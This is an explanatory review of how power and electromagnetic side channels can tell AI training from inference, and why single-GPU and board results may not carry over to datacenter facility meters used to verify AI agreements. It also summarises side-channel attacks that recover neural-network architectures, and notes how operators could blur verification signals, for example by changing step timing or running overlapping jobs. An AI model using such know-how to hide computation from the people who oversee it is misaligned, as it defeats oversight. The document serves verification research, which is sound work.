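# How workload fingerprinting results carry over from single devices to shared datacenter clusters

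## What workload fingerprinting measures and where the sensor sits

Workload fingerprinting uses the signals a processor gives off to infer which program, or kind of program, it is running. These signals include electric current, magnetic emissions, heat and the readings a chip reports about itself. Security researchers call such a signal a side channel because it reveals something about a computation without being the computation's output. In AI, the processor is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and the usual question is whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference).

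Published workload classifiers often reach 95 to 100% accuracy, but mostly on a small board or a single GPU running one job. In a production datacenter, jobs may share a chip, one training run may span thousands of GPUs, and the sensor may be far from all of them. How well the laboratory results carry over depends first on what makes up the signal and where the sensor is.

### Why computation changes power draw

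A chip's logic consists of billions of transistors acting as switches, and every flip charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The standard equation for the power of such a chip is

P = αCV²f + P_static

P is power in watts, C is the total capacitance of the logic, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the fraction of C that toggles in one clock cycle. P_static is the power that leaks through the transistors even when none switches. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, write P_static as leakage current times voltage and note that it has grown as transistors have shrunk.

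A program affects the power in this equation mainly through α. Large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic units toggling, while a GPU waiting for data leaves most of them idle. The program also affects V and f indirectly, because the GPU adjusts its voltage and clock to the load. Switching power depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering both voltage and clock by 10% cuts it by about 27% if α is unchanged.

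Inferring computation from power is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) divides the switching term by the number of operations per second. The clock frequency cancels, leaving an energy per operation of αCV²/N, where N is the number of operations per clock cycle. That energy varies with the values the chip multiplies, the number format, the voltage and where the data is stored. The paper cites a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation for an older manufacturing process. A few high-energy operations can therefore draw as much power as many low-energy ones, so you can't determine how much computation ran from a reading in watts alone. Fingerprinting partly avoids this problem by relying more on how power changes over time than on its level.

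### The rhythm of training and of inference

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and produces predictions. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which indicate how each of the model's weights should change to reduce the error. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradients to update the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Inference uses only the forward pass.

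The forward and backward passes of training are heavy on arithmetic. The weight update that follows reads and rewrites many numbers but does little arithmetic on each, so memory speed limits it and the arithmetic units go idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded seventeen language models on one NVIDIA H200, a datacenter GPU, and concluded that this idle period distinguishes training most clearly.

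Training on many GPUs adds a phase, usually between the backward pass and the update. Each GPU has processed its own share of the batch, and the GPUs must now combine their gradients over the network. In synchronous training, none can start the next step until this exchange is finished, so they all go idle together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on smoothing the resulting power swings, reports that an NVIDIA H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds. It estimates that the draw of a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 megawatts to 7 at each exchange.

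The iteration cadence is the rate at which steps repeat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume it is about once a second. Real jobs can be much slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production measurements on H100 systems in which power swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes faster fluctuations on top of these swings, some shorter than a millisecond, which occur because different pieces of GPU code start and finish within each phase.

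A GPU training alone has no other GPUs to exchange data with, so it never shows the deep communication dip. The single-GPU fingerprint relies heavily on the optimiser update, while the cluster fingerprint relies heavily on the exchange, so success with one is only indirect evidence about the other.

Language model inference has two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). During prefill, each weight fetched from memory serves many tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, the model has to fetch the weights again for every token. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that an H200 needs about 206 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy, while decode for a single user provides about one useful operation per byte. *The Cost of Context*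 (2026) describes the usual result as a short phase at high power followed by a longer one at lower power.

How large the difference is depends on the hardware and the set-up:

- *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, measured 75 to 100% of rated power during prompt reading on all its platforms. Generation took 50 to 60% on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and idling about 20%. On a Cerebras chip the two phases drew the same power.
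- *RPU* (2026) found a wider gap on an H100, 90% against 34%.
- *AIMeter* (2025) reports a difference in peak power of nearly 90 watts for a small Llama model.
- *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found nearly constant power on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board, and explains it by the energy that memory traffic itself consumes.

A GPU reading prompts can thus draw about as much power as one in the middle of a training step, so power level alone will not separate them. Timing distinguishes them better. A busy service receives requests irregularly and reshuffles its batch at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues, in their datacentre paper, model inference as fluctuation without a fixed rhythm, whereas synchronous training produces a narrow spectral peak at its cadence. They based their model of inference on how serving software schedules its work and chose the amplitudes themselves,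 without measuring inference at a facility.

### From trace to verdict

A sensor produces a trace, a recording of the signal over time. Software cuts the trace into windows, each a few seconds to a few minutes long, and a classifier produces one result per window. Gargiulo and Kulp's windows last five seconds at ten million samples a second, so each contains 50 million numbers. Few classifiers take that many numbers directly, so the next stage reduces each window to a short list of features. Gargiulo and Kulp use 30, most of which describe how the signal's energy is spread across high and low frequencies. None of the 30 depends on the signal's absolute size.

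Their classifier is a random forest, in which several hundred decision trees vote. It first separates AI work from everything else, then training from inference. It outputs a score, such as the estimated probability of training, and a threshold determines the final classification. Rahman and Tajdari observe that the right threshold depends on who is using the classifier. A regulator looking for covert training would set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set it higher to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

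Another design uses no examples of training workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fits a model only to recordings of permitted work and flags whatever looks unlike it. The threshold is set so that 5% of a separate set of permitted windows would exceed it, and an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged.

Any figure reported from this pipeline depends on what the windows contain and what counts as unseen test data. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, and Kimpson excludes windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. That is reasonable for short steps, but if a job's steps take twenty seconds, many five-second windows would contain no update. Unseen test data can mean a new recording of a familiar model, a new model, or a GPU type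 absent from the classifier's training data, and the last is usually much harder than the first.

The measures themselves are simple. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 windows, 100 of which contain training (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No training | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (95 + 855) / 1,000, or 95%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of training windows that the detector flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of non-training windows that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 95 of 140, or about 68%.

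Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is, since one that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these windows. Precision depends on how common training is. With 500 windows of each kind and the same two error rates, it would rise from 68% to 95% even though the detector had not improved.

### Where the sensor can sit

Electricity reaches a large datacenter at around 13,800 volts. In the layout Jensen and colleagues describe, it then passes through a substation, backup supplies, distribution units and racks before reaching the processor at about one volt. A sensor can sit at almost any point along this path, and each move away from the processor adds more equipment to the reading.

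| Position | What the reading adds together | Rough sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power rail | The circuits on one chip, or on part of it | Millions of samples a second or more |
| GPU supply cable | One GPU board: processor, memory, voltage converters | 200,000 to 10 million a second |
| On-chip counters | One GPU board for power; separate readings for temperature, clocks and so on | 1 to 10 a second |
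| Server | Often four or eight GPUs, with ordinary processors, memory, storage and fans | 1 to 10 a second |
| Rack | Several servers and their power equipment | Up to about 10 a second |
| Facility | Every rack in every room, plus cooling and conversion losses | About 10 a second |

Measuring at the power rail requires access to the circuit board and an oscilloscope or similar instrument. A current probe requires less access because it clamps around the GPU's supply cable. Kimpson used the same probe model as Gargiulo and Kulp. It responds only to current that changes at least 34 times a second, so it can't measure average power. It can still detect a once-a-second rhythm in the load, because the fast ripple in the current grows and shrinks with the load. Kimpson tracks the ripple's strength in two-millisecond frames. The probe also misses the power the board draws through its slot in the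 computer, which can be up to 75 watts (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023, *Part-time Power Measurements*).

On-chip counters are the cheapest source because the sensors are already there. Their readings, known as telemetry, come mostly through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. Rahman and Tajdari poll nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. Polling faster gains little, since NVIDIA's power reading changes only about ten times a second (*PowerSensor3*, 2025). Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time, with an error of about ±5%. A bigger worry for an outsider is that the readings pass through software the datacenter's operator controls.

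A power reading taken at the server or farther out combines different hardware. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) logged the power of a server with four H100s and two CPUs every 0.1 seconds. They used the chips' own counters, which leave out the fans and conversion losses that a meter at the plug would include. A standard rack holds about 8 to 12 such servers, and a modern AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts. At the facility input, computing equipment may account for as much as 90% of the load, and most of the rest is cooling and power conversion.

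From here on, "facility meter" means any meter on the electrical supply to a rack, a row or the whole site that measures the combined draw of everything on that supply. Kimpson and colleagues expect that the meters an outside party could realistically install and protect from tampering will be facility meters. Such a meter takes about ten samples a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and the wiring between the devices and the meter also filters the signal.

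### Who wants the answer

Attackers were the first to fingerprint workloads. Sanjaya and colleagues survey attacks that used power measurements to recover encryption keys, private inputs and the architectures of proprietary AI models. An attacker can often buy the same device as the victim, run known programs on it for as long as necessary, and pick the target that leaks the most information.

Cluster operators have a more ordinary interest in workload fingerprinting, as they need to plan power. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier study of cloud datacenters in which training left about 3% of the power budget unused at its peaks and inference left about 21%. An operator who knows which servers run inference can therefore fit more of them on the same power supply. Operators also trust their own telemetry and can check it against job records.

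Verifiers of AI agreements are in a worse position. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how one state could confirm that another's known chips are not being used in a large prohibited training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, one of which relies on external sensors such as power meters. In both proposals, the verifier tries to attribute enough chip-hours to permitted work that the remainder would be too few for a violation. The verifier can therefore misclassify individual windows as long as the errors do not add up to a training run.

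Laboratory studies usually have one sensor per GPU and labelled examples from the same GPU or a similar one, but a verifier can't count on either. The operator, which may be a state, controls the software and has good reason to keep its code secret. Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads from power and similar measures is likely to be difficult under those conditions, but more feasible if inspectors can first record a workload's power signature while reviewing its code. Baker and colleagues also raise the problem of cost. A few standard electricity meters might cover a whole datacenter, but precise readings for each chip could require thousands of extra devices inside the servers, and compromising on one sensor per rack widens the error.

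## Why FPGAs and embedded boards give near-perfect accuracy

Most research on the physical side channels of neural networks has used small, cheap hardware. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 studies that tried to recover a network's structure, weights or inputs from its power draw, emissions or timing. Thirteen used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, eight used ordinary processors or microcontrollers, and six used a GPU. Small devices are much easier to measure than a server in someone else's datacenter, and three experiments show how much the published accuracies depend on this ease of measurement.

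### Three experiments on single boards

*HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for a classifier that distinguishes five states of an Artix-7 FPGA: AES encryption, elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), SHA-256 hashing, a small neural network processing 16-by-16-pixel images, and idling. The FPGA is on a board made for evaluating hardware security, which has a small resistor, called a shunt, in the line that supplies the FPGA's logic core. The voltage across the shunt is proportional to the current the core draws. The recorder samples that voltage in step with the FPGA's clock, starting when a pin on the board signals that a circuit has begun to run.

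They collected about 10,000 training traces and 100 test traces per class, and reduced each trace to 21 features describing its shape and frequency content. A first random forest slides a window of 129 samples along the trace to look for AES, and a second sorts the remaining traces into the other four classes. Neither made an error, but 100 test traces per class are too few to rule out a small error rate. A classifier with a true error rate of 3% would still get 100 independent traces right about one time in twenty.

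The score was also 100% on "mixed" traces, for which the chip held both the AES and the ECC circuit but ran only one of them. A register sent the start signal to that circuit alone. The other received the clock signal but did no work, so it added only background. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports a single active workload at a time.

The recorder settings also differed by class. AES finishes within a few tens of clock cycles, so its traces have 130 samples at the full rate. For ECC, SHA-256 and idling, the recorder kept one sample in a hundred and stored 24,500 per trace, so those traces cover almost 19,000 times as much real time. A window of 129 samples therefore covers a hundred times as much time in an ECC trace as in an AES trace. This alone would change the two features that mattered most for detecting AES, since both describe where the signal's energy lies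 in the spectrum. The classifier may have learned the recorder settings along with the circuits, and an outside observer couldn't choose settings this way without already knowing what was running. Recording all five classes with the same settings would show how much this matters. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves warn that a perfect score may reflect overfitting to one controlled set of conditions.

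The Jetson Nano, a small computer with an NVIDIA GPU, is closer to datacenter hardware. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image-recognition networks on one and sampled its electromagnetic emissions a billion times a second. They first scanned the whole chip to find where it leaked most, and a pin again marked the start of each run. They also set the GPU's clock to 76 MHz, although *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) lists a maximum of 920 MHz for the same device. The slower clock let the oscilloscope take about 13 samples per clock cycle, when it would have taken about one at full speed.

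This test was fairly strict in one respect, because it used weights the classifier had not been trained on. The researchers made eight copies of every network, each with different random weights, and kept three for the test. The classifier still identified 99% of 900 test traces, each from a single run. The trace varies a lot with the type, number and size of the layers but barely with the weights.

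Much of the difference between the networks' signals was visible to the naked eye. The three DenseNets produce very similar patterns but have different run times, and run time also distinguishes the EfficientNets from the MobileNets they resemble. When run times are similar, the shape of the signal helps. For example, NASNet runs for about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal often drops nearly to zero. Horváth and colleagues therefore call the near-perfect accuracy unsurprising. Their classifier also had to choose only among 15 networks it had already seen, whereas a datacenter monitor may encounter others.

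Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a far slower sensor in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*. They measured the voltage and current of a Raspberry Pi 400 times a second while it ran six image networks. For each group of five images, they computed only the mean, median and spread of the power. A standard classifier using these features reached an average accuracy of 96.5%, and 95.17% after they added versions of each network with altered layers, mostly at the output end.

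So few readings were enough partly because the Pi is slow. In the paper's example, 24 images produce 24 clear peaks over roughly 13 seconds, or about 200 readings per image. Accuracy depends on the number of readings per repetition of the work, so a datacenter's slow meters are less of a problem than they seem. A facility meter taking ten samples a second would get about ten readings per one-second training step, and more if steps take longer.

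Other parts of the set-up also helped. Xiang and colleagues cut off the low-power phases at the start and end of each run. They also split the groups at random 4:1 into training and test data, so the classifier probably saw near-neighbours of every test example. In a harder test, the classifier had to distinguish four versions of the same network that differed in the share of weights set to zero. Accuracy averaged 76% but was only 54% for AlexNet, while guessing would give 25%.

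None of the three experiments included training, so their results show only that one inference job can be distinguished from another, or from encryption. Determining whether training can be distinguished from inference would require separate evidence.

### Six helpful conditions and what replaces them

When the start time is known, all traces of a job line up, so a given position in the trace always corresponds to the same operation. An outside observer of a datacenter has no trigger pin to mark the start, so a window may begin halfway through a step or span two jobs. This matters less for training jobs, which repeat the same step for days or weeks, so the frequencies in a window stay much the same wherever it begins. Horváth and colleagues also told networks apart on a Jetson without aligning the traces. A known start time is probably the easiest of the six conditions to do without.

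With a fixed clock, the same job takes nearly the same time on every run. Datacenter GPUs adjust their clocks as they work, and the same research group met this problem on small boards when it stopped slowing the GPU down. For *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues ran two Jetson models at full speed and found a lot of jitter and an unstable clock. They tried a method that aligns traces at every point in time, but it also weakened the signal. They needed precise timing because they were trying to recover individual weights. Workload fingerprinting can tolerate more variation. If the clock slows by 5% during a job limited by arithmetic, a one-second step takes about 1.05 seconds, and a classifier that allows for small timing shifts will still recognize the pattern. Changes in clock speed may even help identify the workload, since Gargiulo and Kulp list clock speed among the readings that depend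 on it.

The loss of a single active job is more serious. In a datacenter, jobs can overlap because tenants share a chip, and they almost always overlap at a facility meter. Power draws add up, but the features that a classifier uses generally do not. Suppose that a second device behind the Raspberry Pi's meter drew a constant 100 watts. The mean and the median would both rise by 100 watts, and two of Xiang and colleagues' three features would no longer match the training data. The spread would survive a constant load, but not a fluctuating one. For two independent loads with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the meter shows

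σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the job of interest has a spread of 1 watt and its neighbour has a spread of 10 watts (again invented numbers), the total is 10.05 watts, so the first job barely affects this feature. A classifier can recover some of the first job's signal at frequencies where the neighbour's power varies little, which is why a regular cadence is so useful at a shared meter. *BarraCUDA* also discusses programs that run on one GPU at the same time. Horvath and colleagues expect little trouble from them on small GPUs, because a single network already fills the chip. By the same reasoning, a large datacenter GPU leaves more room for a second job.

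The sensor on the FPGA board took a very direct measurement. Chowdhury and colleagues write that its measuring point avoids the noise, power gating and voltage scaling found in larger chips, and a datacenter GPU is likely to have all three. Probe position matters even on embedded boards. With their first probe, Horvath and colleagues found no GPU signal at the surface of the Jetson Orin Nano's chip, but they did find one at some nearby capacitors. They later found a signal at the surface too, using a probe for higher frequencies. They suggest that a desktop or datacenter GPU might require several probes at once, because its work is spread over many more processing blocks.

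In a datacenter, an external sensor sits farther from the processor, and the voltage converters and capacitors in between smooth out the fastest changes, so the details of single clock cycles largely disappear. This may matter little at the supply cable, because Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the spectral content of AI workloads lies below about 20 kHz. But a facility meter takes ten samples a second, so it can only represent rhythms slower than five cycles a second. That would include the training cadence but hardly any of the detail that distinguished the networks on the Jetson.

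All three board experiments used the same device for training and testing. The survey by Horváth and colleagues lists access to an identical practice device as a standard assumption in this research, but boards of the same model can still differ. In *s-MDM* (2026), an attack prepared on one board failed to recover the encryption key from a nominally identical one. Key recovery depends on finer detail than workload fingerprinting, so this failure probably overstates how hard it is to move a workload classifier from one GPU to another. A datacenter operator can avoid most of the problem by recording labelled jobs on its own machines, but a verifier may have to rely on recordings from other GPUs.

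The last condition is that the workloads differ greatly in run time. This helped on the FPGA and the Jetson, but not on the Raspberry Pi, where the features did not include run time. Datacenter jobs last for hours or weeks and a classifier works on windows of equal length, so total run time does not help classify a single window. This clue was also absent from Gargiulo and Kulp's GPU experiment, because they ran every workload in a loop throughout each recording. In that respect, their task was harder than the ones on the boards and closer to datacenter monitoring.

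The duration of one training step partly replaces run time as a clue to which model is training, but it is a weaker clue because the operator can change it by changing the batch size. A long job also allows thousands of repetitions to be combined, an advantage the board experiments did not use. A job with one-second steps completes 86,400 steps in a day. Averaging them would strengthen a perfectly regular signal, relative to independent noise, by a factor of √86,400, or almost 300. A real job would gain less, because the timing of its steps drifts and some of the noise behind a shared meter is also regular.

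### From a readable board to a readable cluster

The board experiments establish only that information about a workload leaks at the source. How much of it reaches a distant meter in a cluster depends on everything between the two, which none of the experiments measured, so a workload that is identifiable on a board may not be identifiable in a cluster.

Information theory makes the gap precise. Let W be the workload, X the power that the processors draw and Y the reading at the meter. If the workload affects the meter only through the power drawn, the data-processing inequality applies:

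I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Identifying one of 15 equally likely networks takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits. A perfect classifier at the chip would show that X contains all 3.9 bits. Even then, the reading Y could contain anywhere from none to all of them.

A workload may be easier to identify on a cluster than on a single board in one respect. The cluster's power signal includes the draw of every GPU in the job and, in synchronous training, the shared communication pauses that a single board lacks. Accuracy on a board is therefore not an upper limit for accuracy on a cluster, even though some of the cluster's signal is lost on the way to the meter.

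Changing the sensor can reduce accuracy even when the new one is no farther from the device. *EM-X-DL* (2020) compared power and electromagnetic traces of the same encryption program across seven devices. The signal's variance was about 90 times that of the noise in the power traces (19.6 decibels), but only about twice that of the noise in the electromagnetic traces (3.1 decibels). A neural network design that had exceeded 99% accuracy on power traces was useless on the electromagnetic ones, even when they came from the device it had trained on. Noise also limits attempts to recover a model's weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues found that extraction worked on noise-free simulated traces but failed at realistic noise levels.

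Other recent work shows that the signal can survive at a distance. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, detected emissions related to a language model's computation 100 centimetres from a consumer GPU, through glass, although they note that parallel execution generally adds noise. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna tuned to about 5 GHz to reconstruct the architectures of networks running on five models of consumer GPU, with a range of up to 6 metres. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy. Methods designed for clean signals next to the GPU did much worse on these noisy recordings, so the group had to build new noise removal and a new classifier. A classifier developed at close range may therefore fail at a distance even when the signal still contains the information it needs.

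The antenna results are good evidence that a sensor can work without touching the hardware, but weak evidence about facility meters. Radio waves at several gigahertz travel through the air, while a facility meter reads slow changes in current after the power equipment has filtered them. The experiments also targeted individual GPUs running inference, with no cluster of similar machines around them.

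A direct test would simultaneously record one real training job at the GPU supply cable, the rack and the facility input, then compare the classifier's accuracy at the three points. Kimpson and colleagues describe part of this test, measuring real training on many GPUs with an external meter, as the natural next step after their synthetic model.

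## One datacenter GPU running one job

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment included a datacenter GPU and training, both of which were absent from the board experiments. Their classifier sorted recordings from a current probe on the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the language models it was tested on were not in its training data. The result is strong evidence about a sensor at the cable, but it is little guide to a facility meter, which records a different part of the signal.

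### The recordings

NVIDIA sells the H200 as an SXM module rated at up to 700 watts and as an NVL card rated at up to 600 watts. Gargiulo and Kulp used the NVL card and clamped the probe around all the positive wires of its supply cable. A trial at 100 million samples per second showed little signal above 1 MHz, so they made the main recordings at a nominal 10 million samples per second.

The seventeen language models have between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each ran inference and three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added ones. Gradient accumulation processes several small batches and sums their gradients before a single update. The researchers recorded each combination of model and task ten times, for five seconds each, which gave 680 traces. They reloaded the model before each run so that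 the GPU's earlier state would not affect the trace. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, sorting, memory copies and bare matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication is a useful test because it keeps the same arithmetic units busy as a language model does.

For each model, inference used the same batch size as training and consisted only of forward passes over 512-token inputs. The GPU processed prompts but never ran decode, the answer-generating step that usually takes up most of the time in serving a chatbot. Testing only prompt processing makes training and inference harder to tell apart in one way, because it is the kind of inference that most resembles training.

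### How the classifier recognizes training

Of the classifier's 30 features, 22 describe the signal's spectrum, mostly as the share of its power in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight describe the envelope, which is the strength of the current's fast ripple, computed every two milliseconds. They include how often the envelope repeats, how regular the repetition is and how much of the window is quiet. None of the features depends on the signal's absolute size. This prevents the classifier from using a model's overall power draw as a shortcut, but it also leaves out the quantity that an ordinary power meter measures best.

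Nearly all of the recorded signal's power is below 20 kHz. Higher frequencies contribute about 0.4% of the power during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and about 1.5% during the optimiser update. In separate recordings, Kimpson found that 99.3% of a training trace's variance was below 20 kHz. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

The optimiser update stands out because it waits on memory, so the ripple weakens for a moment. Gargiulo and Kulp measure the depth of this dip as

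depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the ripple) / (median ripple)

A depth of 0 means the ripple never weakens, and 0.5 means it falls to half its usual strength. The forward and backward passes are fairly flat and give values near 0. An idle GPU can also produce a dip, but it gives off mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, whereas most of the signal remaining during an update is below 10 kHz.

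To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, the researchers split the models into five groups and tested it on each group in turn, after training it on the other four. They repeated this with different groupings and averaged the results. The accuracy was 96.6%, or about 32 errors in 930 traces. Labeling every trace "training" would give an accuracy of 54.8%, because 510 of the traces are from training.

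They also report a macro-F1 of 0.955, which is harder to inflate in this way. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three classes equally, regardless of how many traces each class has. A classifier that always predicts "training" would score only about 0.24.

These scores are good, but the sample is smaller than the count of 930 traces suggests. The traces are ten repeats each of 93 workloads, and performance on new language models was measured on only seventeen of those workloads. Kimpson reanalysed the same traces at 200,000 samples a second with 25 similar features and got 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891, which ranged from 0.845 to 0.945 across the five test groups. The lower sampling rate probably isn't the main reason Kimpson's scores were lower, since Gargiulo and Kulp kept about 95% accuracy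 at comparable rates. Feature choice and signal processing seem to change the scores by several percentage points. The basic finding still held, as Kimpson's macro-F1 dropped to 0.306 with shuffled labels.

### How fast the sensor has to be

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested how much of the sampling speed they needed by throwing samples away. In the most extreme case they reduced the rate 256-fold. From a nominal 10 million samples a second, that leaves

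10,000,000 / 256 ≈ 39,000

or about 38,000 from the true rate of 9.77 million. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. It was actually lower, at 92.1%, when they kept twice as many samples, so differences of two or three points between rates shouldn't be taken too seriously. The result fits the spectrum. A recorder taking 38,000 samples a second can represent frequencies up to about 19 kHz, which covers almost all of the signal.

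An older experiment had already shown that a cheap sensor of about this speed could pick up a lot of information from a GPU's supply cable. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of the cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second, aiming to reconstruct a network's architecture from one round of inference. The GPU briefly has to synchronize between operations, such as a convolution and the activation function after it, and this causes sharp drops in the signal that divide the trace into segments.

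The classifier, a recurrent neural network trained on signals from 500 networks, labelled each sample with the operation that produced it. On an NVIDIA Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of samples correctly. About three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which it almost never missed (F1 0.994). It did much worse on rare operations such as average pooling (F1 0.499), but still recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks.

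Maia and colleagues recorded no training, so their experiment can't show whether training can be distinguished from inference. It does support the narrower claim that tens of thousands of samples a second are enough at the cable. But even 38,000 samples a second is about 3,800 times the rate of a facility meter, which is likely to take ten.

### Why a facility meter records a different signal

Testing the classifier after discarding samples to bring the rate down to ten a second wouldn't answer the question, because the probe removed the slow part of the signal before it was recorded.

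The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around the cable. The voltage it produces is

v = M × (di/dt)

where i is the current in the cable and M depends on the coil. A steady current has a di/dt of zero and produces no voltage, however large it is. An electronic integrator turns v back into a reading of current, but it can't restore the steady part. *High Performance Rogowski Current Transducers* (2019) describes this limit and shows that the response fades gradually below a corner frequency instead of stopping dead. For Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, the corner is at 34 Hz. In the coils that paper describes, the response falls a hundredfold for each tenfold drop in frequency. If this probe behaves the same way, a power swing that repeats once a second shows up at roughly a thousandth of its true size.

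The manufacturer's manual, Micsig's *Rogowski AC Current Probe RCP Series* (2026), expresses this as a droop of 35% per millisecond in the reading after a sudden jump in current. If the reading keeps falling at that rate, only about 1% of the jump is left after ten milliseconds. A half-second compute phase therefore causes a brief blip when it starts, after which the probe registers only the ripple.

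A facility meter has the opposite limitation. At ten samples a second it can represent nothing above 5 Hz, so the two instruments have no frequencies in common:

| | Current probe on the GPU's cable | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per second | About 10 million | About 10 |
| Frequencies recorded | 34 Hz to about 5 million Hz | 0 to 5 Hz |
| Average power | No | Yes |
| Once-a-second training rhythm | Indirectly, in the strength of the ripple | Directly, as a rise and fall in power |

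In these recordings, "below 20 kHz" therefore means from about 34 Hz to 20 kHz, and the meter can't measure any of that range. It also misses most of the region below 200 Hz, where the phases differ most.

Slow changes do still affect the probe's signal. A simple way to write the current in the cable is

i(t) = I(t) + a(t) r(t)

Here I(t) is the slowly changing average current, r(t) is a fast ripple of constant strength, and a(t) is a slowly changing factor that scales the ripple. The probe removes I(t), but the envelope of its signal still gives a(t). A facility meter averages out the ripple and keeps I(t).

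The ripple and average power may both follow the training step, but they needn't change by the same proportion. When the ripple halves during an optimiser update, average power might fall by half, by a tenth or hardly at all. The probe's readings can't distinguish these cases, so the depth of their dips doesn't predict how far power falls.

The update may also be too short for a facility meter to measure accurately. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and, according to NVIDIA, can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so one pass through the whole memory takes about 29 milliseconds. An update that reads and rewrites most of the memory should last tens of milliseconds, or longer if the software makes several passes. If each meter reading averages over 100 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond dip in power appears at less than a third of its true depth.

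The little direct evidence on slow power changes from a single GPU is discouraging. Kimpson and colleagues used an A100's own telemetry to measure the power of this older datacenter GPU while it trained at full load. Each training step changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, which they put at about 0.4% of the board's power. A cluster might be easier to read, because power can drop much further when many GPUs pause together to exchange gradients. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of training, which is based on published measurements, it falls by about 30%. The single-GPU recordings don't contain that pause, and a facility meter's readings don't contain the fast ripple. Accuracy with the probe, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show how accurate fingerprinting would be at the meter.

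### What the recordings leave out

Every workload ran in a continuous loop, so the GPU was active throughout each recording. Real inference services have lulls, and training jobs sometimes pause to save their progress or wait for data. Gargiulo and Kulp also chose how many small batches to accumulate so that every training trace contained a complete optimiser update. For three of the larger models they had to lower that number, which gave steps of 1.06 to 1.24 seconds and about four updates per trace. A trace of the same length from a job with much longer steps would often contain no update.

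No recording lasts longer than five seconds, so the experiment also can't show whether a classifier stays reliable over hours or days. Kimpson later made much longer recordings on an H200 from the same provider, some of them with two jobs sharing the GPU. Kimpson fitted a detector to about four minutes of a model generating text, then tested it on other stretches of the same work. It flagged 11% of the windows from the rest of that run as unfamiliar, and 29% of the windows from other days. The detector had very little data to learn from, so these figures are better evidence of the need to record on several days than of how well a carefully built detector would do.

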